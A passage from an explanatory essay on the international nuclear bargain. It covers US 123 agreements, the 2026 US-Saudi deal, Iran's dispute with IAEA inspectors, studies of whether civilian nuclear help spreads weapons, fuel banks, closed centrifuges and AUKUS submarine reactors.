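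If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand back everything it supplied. Another section of the Act cuts off exports after such a breach, unless the president waives the cut-off. A buyer is unlikely to ship back a radioactive power station, so the practical threat is to stop selling fresh fuel, which most power reactors need every year or two. The threat is much weaker against a buyer that has its own enrichment plant or another supplier.

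The United Arab Emirates signed the strictest version of these agreements, known as the "gold standard", in 2009, giving up enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea's agreement allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission agrees. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, got its agreement through a special act of Congress. A 123 agreement permits trade but doesn't require it, and no American company has sold India a reactor since the two governments concluded theirs in 2008.

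### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association notes in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a 123 agreement. The agreement the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 could change that.

Before any enrichment under the deal begins, the two governments must complete a two-year study of uranium enrichment and conversion (which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use) and then agree in writing. The first limit is 5 percent, and they could raise it to 20 percent after a second study. That is a large step because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done at 20 percent. The agreement rules out handing over secret data such as centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans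 would build and run in Saudi Arabia without letting Saudi staff see how it works.

The deal does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The kingdom has had a basic safeguards agreement since 2009, and in 2024 it gave up an exemption that had suspended most of the checks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Under a separate US-Saudi safeguards agreement, the IAEA will also carry out inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the two countries work together. If a question remains after a visit, the parties must consult the IAEA. Inspectors do not appear to get a right to visit undeclared sites, the main thing the Additional Protocol was written to provide.

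Critics think this is a bad trade because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. The Arms Control Association also doubts that a black box would keep the technology from Saudi Arabia. Information could leak during the study or when Saudi regulators ask for it, and the government could seize the plant if relations broke down. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years.

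Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on the Iran negotiations, is more positive. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026), he points out that the study must weigh proliferation risk as well as economics, and that the 5 percent limit would keep an inspected plant a reasonable distance from weapons material. He also argues that requiring American consent at so many points amounts to a veto over Saudi projects, though he still worries about cheating and precedent.

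Nephew's case holds for the sites the agreement covers, but a secret plant would be somewhere else. Neither Russia nor China has sold Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer conditions, despite their existing nuclear cooperation with the kingdom, although defenders of the agreement often argue that one of them would do so without it. Russia generally prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. The precedent may matter more than the Saudi plant. The UAE's agreement entitles it to terms as good as those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so it could ask to reopen its promise not to enrich.

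The 30-year US-Saudi nuclear agreement went to Congress on August 24 and takes effect after 90 days in session unless Congress blocks it. On December 8 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a blocking resolution, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), so the agreement could come into force in December. President Trump has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could still make the deal hard to carry out, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states.

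### Iran and the inspectors

Iran is the hardest current test of the bargain. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections then found that the country had broken its obligations. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them.

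On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

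Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the bombing. They have inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the war. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits the IAEA director's estimate of up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half.

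The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026 and again hit nuclear sites. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

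Grossi has the better legal argument, since Iran is still bound by the treaty and the four Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. But Iran's fear has some basis. A state that accepts inspection gives outsiders a detailed picture of its nuclear sites, and other governments considering closer inspection will have noticed that Iran's declared plants were bombed anyway.

### The complaint of the states without weapons

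Many non-nuclear-weapon states say that suppliers have steadily added controls to a bargain that was supposed to be settled, reducing the sharing they were promised. Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, complains that peaceful programmes have met decades of suspicion despite Article IV. Iran is not neutral, but many other states make the same complaint, which long predates Iran's own case.

The nuclear bargain has favored suppliers and nuclear-armed states in several ways. Supplier countries wrote the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules among themselves, and most buyers had no vote. The Additional Protocol began as a voluntary measure and became a condition for buying the most sensitive technology. India got nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while treaty members that had given up weapons faced tighter terms. The five nuclear powers promised in Article VI of the treaty to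 negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all of them still have nuclear arsenals.

It is also easier to check whether a state has kept its side of the exchange than whether its suppliers have kept theirs. Inspectors measure a state's plutonium in kilograms, but nobody measures whether suppliers have facilitated the "fullest possible exchange", and Article IV sets no quantity, deadline or penalty.

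Suppliers reply that they would not sell without inspection and that they never promised enrichment plants. Most non-nuclear-weapon states have also ratified an Additional Protocol and have shown little interest in enriching uranium, which suggests that the controls burden them less than critics claim. However, some of these states may have ratified partly because sellers made it a condition of supply.

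Members argue about the bargain at review conferences, normally held every five years, where a final document needs consensus. The 2015 conference failed because members disagreed over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the text in 2022 over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. Members had scheduled the 2026 conference to open in New York in late April, two months after the second war on Iran began.

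### The seven parts

The nuclear bargain is weaker than a compulsory licence in that nobody can force a particular supplier to share technology, but its conditions and inspections are much stronger.

| Part | The nuclear bargain |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Joining the treaty gives a state a claim to peaceful cooperation, but each supplier decides whether to sell |
| Beneficiary | Non-nuclear-weapon states that accept safeguards |
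| Thing transferred | Reactors, fuel, training and information; suppliers usually withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology |
| Price | The commercial price, plus the promise never to acquire nuclear weapons |
| Conditions | Peaceful use, safeguards on all nuclear material, physical protection, and the supplier's consent to pass on, enrich or reprocess what it supplied |
| Enforcement | IAEA accounting and inspection, reports to the Security Council, and cut-offs by suppliers |
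| Withdrawal | A state can leave the treaty on three months' notice; a supplier can stop sales and demand its goods back, but the state keeps what its engineers have learned |

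## Whether peaceful nuclear sharing spread the bomb

About 30 countries run nuclear power stations and nine have nuclear weapons, so most countries that accepted peaceful nuclear help did not build a bomb with it. A few used civilian technology to build one, and political scientists have argued since 2009 about whether they are exceptions or part of a pattern.

### How civilian technology reached weapons programmes

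In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, called CIRUS, and the next year the United States sent 21 tons of heavy water for it. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India didn't need to buy enriched fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the reactor's design as ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the deal predated IAEA safeguards, and nobody inspected the reactor.

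CIRUS was tiny compared with a power station. A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so 275 days at full power would yield about 10 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity. A large power reactor makes about 20 times as much in a year, but its fuel normally stays in the reactor for years and accumulates isotopes that bomb designers don't want. India separated the CIRUS plutonium in its own plant, using a chemical process that the United States had made public in the 1950s, and exploded a device in May 1974. The Indian government called it a peaceful explosion and said it had kept its promise.

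Pakistan got its centrifuge designs by theft. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied the designs and took them home in the mid-1970s. According to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), China then helped Pakistan with enrichment and gave it highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

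Between 1987 and 2002 Khan and his network passed centrifuge technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan took the blame on television in 2004, and Pakistan's government denied involvement. Kroenig counts the sales as state policy because later evidence showed that senior officials, including army chiefs, had supported them. Urenco never agreed to share anything with Pakistan, so the sales are evidence of careless security at an enrichment company more than of a flaw in the nuclear bargain.

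**Research-reactor fuel.** The United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors to dozens of countries and fuelled many of them with weapons-grade uranium, which lets a small reactor produce an intense supply of neutrons. A government could extract bomb material from the fresh fuel with fairly simple chemistry. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb from French and Soviet reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, but the 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme.

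In 1978, the United States began helping reactor operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20 percent. More than 100 research reactors have since switched or closed, and suppliers have taken back much of the old fuel. Most reactors can do nearly the same research with the safer fuel. But in 2010, Iran cited a Tehran research reactor's need for this fuel when it began enriching uranium to just under 20 percent itself. The United States had supplied the reactor with weapons-grade fuel in the 1960s, and Argentina later helped convert it to the less enriched fuel.

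### Studies that found a danger

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether such cases belong to a pattern, using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that every kind of nuclear assistance carries some risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

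The explanation is that peaceful help makes a later weapons programme cheaper. A country with trained engineers and working reactors has already paid for part of the work, so it might pursue weapons in response to a threat that would not have persuaded it to start from nothing. Fuhrmann later used Iran as an example in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank.

A signed agreement is a rough measure of help, though. Miller (2017) reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked instead at the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, through which the agency gives members equipment and training. In 2014 they reported that countries receiving its help with the fuel cycle, the steps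 from uranium mine to used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, which is also responsible for preventing diversion, but the finding does not extend to the programme's work in medicine and farming.

Kroenig looked only at "sensitive" assistance, meaning helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Reactors and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve countries qualified.

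| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | No |
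| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how nuclear help changed a country's yearly risk of getting the bomb. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, recipients had about eight times the risk of other countries (an increase of 711 percent). Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients had a little over four times the risk. When Kroenig compared recipients only with the countries most similar to them, the estimate rose to about 13 times. A country's own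 industry mattered more than the help, as countries above a threshold of steel and electricity production had about 31 times the risk of those below it.

These multiples rest on China, Israel and Pakistan, the only countries that both received sensitive help and got the bomb by 2000. Kroenig reports in a note that the effect is no longer statistically significant if any two of them are left out. Some of the coding is also doubtful. Egypt is on the list because of French help in 1980, but the article's case studies present it as a country that failed to get the bomb after suppliers turned it away.

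The three successes also hardly count as peaceful sharing. The Soviet Union was China's military ally and, in Kroenig's account, feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests, and China gave Pakistan a design too. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor rather than the uranium technology it had bought from Pakistan. Japan and Brazil received help for civilian programmes and have no bomb. The study is therefore strong evidence that helping a country build weapons works, but weaker evidence that civilian sales, such as a reprocessing plant for an electricity company, spread the bomb.

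Still, the fact that some countries never built a bomb doesn't show that such sales are safe, because the United States intervened in the 1970s when suppliers proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sales or winning tighter safeguards in every case.

### The reply that reactors are different

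Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagreed about reactors. Kroenig found that countries that received foreign help with building research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the test. Kroenig suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in return for help. In 2010, the journal that had published Fuhrmann's article printed responses from four scholars, including Kroenig (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*).

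Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek nuclear weapons. From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for other countries. But when Miller also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51 percent for countries with a nuclear energy programme and 0.20 percent for those without one.

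The percentages in the second comparison represent about four weapons programmes begun in countries with nuclear energy and 11 in countries without it. A gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. One of the four countries is Iran, which began its weapons programme after its only power reactor project had stopped during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the evidence for a difference is much weaker. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 percent higher with an energy programme, but the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In seven of Miller's nine models, the odds were lower with an energy programme.

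Miller then looked at the 17 countries that had tried to get the bomb since 1954. Four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). But an American-led consortium had briefly started building power reactors in North Korea before the country's first nuclear test. Counting North Korea among the countries with energy programmes changes the figures to five of ten with and two of seven without, which would look like a clear advantage for countries with nuclear energy.

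Miller argues that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. An energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, and gives other governments something to cut off. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 percent of cases where the country had an energy programme and 52 percent where it didn't. They were right about a third of the time in both groups, but their errors about countries with energy programmes tended to be overestimates. Countries seeking weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme.

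Taiwan shows how the second restraint works. It began a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a large nuclear energy programme that ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977 about American pressure over the weapons work, most Taiwanese officials said the country had to give way, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also depended on American military protection, so fuel can't have been the only reason. South Korea gave up its weapons programme at about the same time under similar pressure.

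Sanctions had much less effect in the four countries that built the bomb. The United States did not threaten France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. The restraints Miller describes therefore depend on a supplier willing to use its power, and American companies now sell few reactors abroad. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union closed off a route to the bomb by restraining competition among suppliers, and that the conditions for doing so may be eroding.

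### Why the statistics can't settle it

So few countries have acquired the bomb that one disputed case can change a result, as Iran and North Korea do in Miller's data. Finding no significant effect also doesn't rule one out. Miller admits that the tests have limited power to detect an effect, but points out that most of the estimates were small and negative. A large danger from power reactors is therefore unlikely, but the tests could easily miss a modest one.

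Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for nuclear help. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. It came to depend on American technology and gave up the idea. But a country that had succeeded this way would look the same in the data as one whose energy programme had led it to want a bomb. In half of the ten countries that Miller lists as having an energy programme while they sought weapons, work on the first power reactor began after the weapons effort.

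Suppliers choose their customers too. Kroenig found in other work that governments tend to give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb anyway. Selection can also make sharing look safer than it is, since suppliers may refuse the riskiest buyers, as happened when Libya tried to buy a power reactor. Researchers can allow for known rivalries and alliances, but they have no measure of how badly a country's leaders privately want a weapon.

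The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can observe a world without the bargain. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, credits American policy for the failure of such forecasts. But that policy combined peaceful help with military alliances, export controls and threats. Kroenig found that treaty members were less likely to get the bomb. This is weak evidence for the treaty, since countries with no interest in weapons had the least to lose by joining.

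If countries had refused to share nuclear technology, there might also have been more secret weapons programmes. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all did much of their weapons work without a nuclear energy programme, and outsiders were slow to understand what they were doing. Countries that couldn't buy reactors would have had no fuel supply for others to cut off, and perhaps no inspectors.

### Reactors and the sensitive step

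The studies disagree less if reactors are distinguished from plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A country with a reactor but neither kind of plant still lacks the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part to get. A country with one of those plants may be able to make the material itself, and it would keep that ability if a supplier stopped deliveries.

The evidence that sharing the sensitive step is dangerous is fairly good. It comes as much from physics and the histories of China, Israel and Pakistan as from Kroenig's statistics, which are too fragile to establish the point alone. The evidence that inspected power reactors add little danger is moderate, because Miller and Kroenig reached similar conclusions with different data, but Fuhrmann did not. The case for treating research reactors and training as safe is weak. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors, and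 Kroenig's list omits India because CIRUS was a reactor, even though it produced the plutonium for the best-known diversion.

India also shows that a country can supply the missing step itself. According to Miller, Scott Kemp has shown that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges on its own, and that most countries that did so went undetected at the time. Refusing to share enrichment technology may therefore do more to delay a determined government than to stop it. Delay is still useful, because a weapons programme can end when the leader changes or the threat disappears.

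Selling a country reactors can also give it a reason to want enrichment or reprocessing. India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their energy programmes to justify plants that later made bomb material. Of 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without getting the bomb, 15 had nuclear energy programmes. Miller rightly regards such countries as much less dangerous than countries with weapons, but several could build a bomb fairly quickly if they decided to.

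Miller nevertheless advises the United States not to insist that buyers make the "gold standard" promise never to enrich or reprocess. Buyers who dislike the promise can go to Russia, and the United States then loses its influence over their programmes. Miller would instead use quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to stop the spread of enrichment plants. Dropping the demand is a much smaller step than helping a buyer enrich, which the 2026 Saudi agreement could lead to.

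## Nuclear services shared without the technology behind them

A country with a power reactor needs enriched uranium, but it doesn't need to know how to enrich it. Since 1946 governments have therefore tried to give other countries the fuel or the finished machine while keeping back the part that could lead to a bomb. The politics has often been harder than the engineering, because a country that accepts a service has to trust the provider not to stop it, and the countries most interested in enrichment have often had the least trust.

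### Explosions on request

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. Any device that could do this could also be used as a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from having one for any purpose. *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024) recounts that these states feared missing out on an important technology and insisted on guaranteed access to its benefits, which led to Article V.

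Under Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, members undertake to make the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to non-nuclear-weapon states without discrimination and under international observation. The charge for the devices must be as low as possible and exclude research and development. These price terms are more generous than those of a compulsory drug licence, under which the patent owner receives a royalty. Countries could request the service through an international body or directly from a nuclear power. Article I forbids the nuclear powers to hand over a device or control of one, so the nuclear powers' own crews would have had to bring it, guard it and set it off.

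No country ever received such an explosion, mainly because the service turned out not to be worth having. The United States carried out 27 tests in its programme, Project Plowshare, between 1961 and 1973. Three of them released natural gas, but the gas was radioactive and nobody sold it. Digging with nuclear explosives throws radioactive debris into the air, and a 1963 treaty had already banned explosions whose debris crossed a border. In 1970 an American commission studying a new canal across Central America concluded that nuclear digging was not ready. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful explosions, all on its own territory. The IAEA studied the subject in the 1970s, but governments never reached the special agreement that Article V called for.

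The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 then banned all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. China had wanted an exception for peaceful ones but settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the question, and only by consensus. The treaty has never entered into force. In 2000, however, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of the test ban, which left no peaceful explosions to provide under the article's promise.

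A government that had planned a harbour around Article V could have done little if the nuclear powers refused to help. India claimed a right to its own peaceful explosives. So did Brazil and Argentina, which gave up the claim only in the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much these claims reflected interest in canals rather than bombs, because the same device would have served for both.

### Fuel in reserve

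Reactor fuel, unlike nuclear excavation, has real customers. A country that buys fuel abroad may worry that its supplier will stop deliveries over an unrelated dispute. This is probably the strongest peaceful reason to build an enrichment plant at home. Fuel assurances are meant to remove that worry by promising backup supplies.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million for a bank of low-enriched uranium if governments contributed another $100 million. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) lists early pledges of $50 million from the United States, $32 million from the European Union, $10 million from the United Arab Emirates and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait and Kazakhstan contributed later. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 (NTI, *The IAEA LEU Bank*). The uranium arrived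 in Kazakhstan in late 2019, 13 years after the offer.

The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the $150 million in pledges covers setting it up and running it until 2036. A country can draw on it only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't buy uranium elsewhere. The country must also have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, have no open safeguards question before the IAEA's board, and pay the market price in advance.

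NTI's original plan for the fuel bank excluded any country with its own enrichment plant. Some developing countries objected to extra conditions of this kind, and the IAEA's board did not require recipients to give up enrichment. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) compares the bank with reserves that individual governments offered.

| Reserve | Size | Who has to release the fuel | Must the recipient give up enrichment? |
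|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | The IAEA | No |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Russia, at the IAEA's request | No |
| American reserve | Fuel diluted from up to 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | The United States | Yes, and reprocessing too |

Britain offers a guarantee instead of a stockpile, promising that politics won't interrupt enrichment services that a country has ordered.

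The IAEA bank protects against a fairly narrow danger. It is large enough for a country with one reactor, but Glaser doubts that it would help South Korea or Ukraine much. It also stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a factory still has to turn into fuel assemblies. Each reactor needs its own type of assembly, so a country whose assembly supplier cuts it off could get uranium from the bank and still be unable to run its reactor. Transport could be a problem too. The first delivery went from France to Russia by ship and then continued by train, and the IAEA has transit agreements with Russia and China. A country in a dispute with one of them might have to ask the other to let its fuel through.

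No country is known to have withdrawn fuel from the bank, and most had little need to. When Glaser wrote, countries that already had enrichment plants or shares in them produced about 80 percent of nuclear electricity, and the other countries mostly trusted the market. Reactor operators can also protect themselves by stockpiling fuel. According to the National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, fresh fuel typically made up less than 10 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and South Korea kept about a year's supply.

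An unused reserve could still be worth its cost if it persuaded countries not to enrich uranium, but there is little evidence that it does. The Emirates, which helped pay for the bank, renounced enrichment in 2009, a decade before the bank had any uranium. The National Academies argue more modestly that a credible offer of fuel makes a country's motives easier to judge. A government that turns down the offer and builds an enrichment plant can no longer convincingly claim that it only wanted a secure supply. This is useful for other governments to know, but it doesn't prevent the plant from being built.

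Countries also wanted enrichment or reprocessing for reasons other than security of supply, and stored uranium does not address those reasons. McGoldrick's list includes national prestige, pressure from powerful nuclear bureaucracies, the hope of selling services abroad and the wish to be able to build a bomb quickly.

### A share in a plant abroad

Owning part of an enrichment plant does not guarantee a supply of fuel. In the 1970s Iran, then ruled by the Shah, acquired an indirect share in Eurodif, a company with a large enrichment plant in France. The partners had seats on the board but no access to the technology. The National Academies point out that Iran's share did not give it access to Eurodif's services either. Iranian officials have often cited this experience to argue that the country can't rely on foreign enrichment.

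Russia opened a similar centre at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007, with Kazakhstan as its first partner. Foreign members can together own up to 49 percent of a company that is entitled to enriched uranium, but a separate, wholly Russian company owns the enrichment plant. The design protects the technology very well, since foreign members have no part in the plant, but it protects their fuel supply less well. Ukraine joined the centre, and McGoldrick counted it among the countries that Angarsk seemed to have persuaded not to enrich. Russia later invaded Ukraine, and a share in a centre on Russian soil is a poor guarantee of fuel for a country at war with Russia.

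In 2007 Germany proposed a jointly owned enrichment plant, supervised by the IAEA, on territory outside any one country's control, but nobody has built it. Such a plant would reduce any single government's power to stop deliveries, though it would still need a host and a company willing to supply centrifuges.

The idea came back in spring 2025, when American negotiators proposed to Iran a consortium in which it and some of its neighbours would share an enrichment plant. The two governments disagreed about where to put the plant, because Iran insisted on enriching on its own soil and the Americans wanted Iranian enrichment to end. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal on June 4, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites nine days later.

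The plant's location affects who could seize it or cut off its supply. Iran could seize a plant on its own territory, or learn from running it. If the plant were in a Gulf state, the host or its allies could stop deliveries to Iran, as Iran believes France did. An earlier American proposal, by Geoffrey Forden and John Thomson in 2007, would have put Iran's plant at Natanz under multinational ownership and gradually supplied it with modern foreign centrifuges. This would have given Iran a secure supply, but it would also have placed better machines in the country that other governments worried about most.

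In 2026 negotiators also had to decide what to do with the uranium Iran had already enriched. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June that Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, was a possible custodian.

### Centrifuges nobody may open

A supplier can also build an enrichment plant in the recipient's country and keep the centrifuges closed. Their sensitive parts are inside an outer casing. The supplier's staff assemble and install the machines, which run without maintenance, so the plant's operators never need to see inside.

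Companies already provide nuclear services on a large scale without sharing the technology behind them. In 2006 the French company Areva bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes centrifuges for Urenco, the European company whose designs A. Q. Khan copied. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), the text of a treaty between Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, requires each government to ensure that shareholders don't get classified information just because they own shares. France therefore has a centrifuge plant, and owned half of the manufacturer, without a right to see how the machines work. ETC also supplied closed centrifuges to Urenco's plant in New Mexico, and Russia has supplied closed centrifuges to China.

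Glaser writes that the operators could still easily work out how fast the rotors spin and how much each machine separates. They would also see how the plant connects its machines, and with time they would become skilled at running it. They would not learn the manufacturing techniques, which Glaser regards as the key to making advanced machines. Glaser judges the approach workable, but notes that the foreign buyers had all been countries with nuclear weapons, where the spread of bomb technology hardly mattered. The black-box plant that Americans might build in Saudi Arabia would be a much harder test.

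Sellers have now agreed among themselves to make closed machines the standard. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), members should avoid passing on design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable, and should supply plants only on terms that don't let the recipient copy them. They should also design plants to make enrichment above 20 percent as difficult as possible. This is a separate precaution, because a closed casing protects a centrifuge's design but doesn't control what the plant is used to make, and inspectors still have to check the uranium.

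The casing also protects only the better designs, since a determined government could probably build basic centrifuges on its own, as Kemp has argued.

Here, unusually, a cut-off is about as risky for the supplier as for the recipient. The recipient depends on the supplier for replacement machines and any expansion. But a plant that needs little maintenance may keep running for years after the supplier's staff have left, so the supplier risks losing control of it. This may be one reason Glaser doubted that the few companies with modern centrifuges would sell them to countries they didn't already know well.

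The United States has also been uneasy about relying on closed foreign machines. A 1992 agreement limits Urenco's technology in New Mexico, and the enriched uranium it produces, to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". American warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas that the government makes in civilian power reactors. In *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memorandum for a member of Congress, Garvey (2012) found that the agreement could be read as either allowing or forbidding the use of Urenco's uranium to fuel those reactors. The Department of Energy has nevertheless insisted that fuel for making tritium must be American uranium enriched with American technology. A country can have an enrichment plant on its own soil and still want another whose owners can't restrict how it uses the uranium.

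### Sealed submarine reactors

Under the AUKUS agreement, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia plans to buy at least three nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, starting in the early 2030s, and then build a new type designed with Britain. The submarines' reactors contain weapons-grade uranium, which Australia could not otherwise get.

Australia is to receive the reactors as complete, welded units that need no refuelling during a submarine's life. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme. Its partners say the fuel could not be used in a weapon without chemical processing in facilities that Australia doesn't have. But Australia must dispose of the reactors when they are retired, so it will eventually hold a good deal of weapons-grade uranium in used fuel.

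Inspection is the weak point. IAEA safeguards agreements let a non-nuclear-weapon state take nuclear material out of routine inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion. Inspectors can't visit a submarine on patrol as they would a power station. Australia has been negotiating special arrangements with the IAEA, and other countries that want nuclear submarines will probably ask for the same terms.

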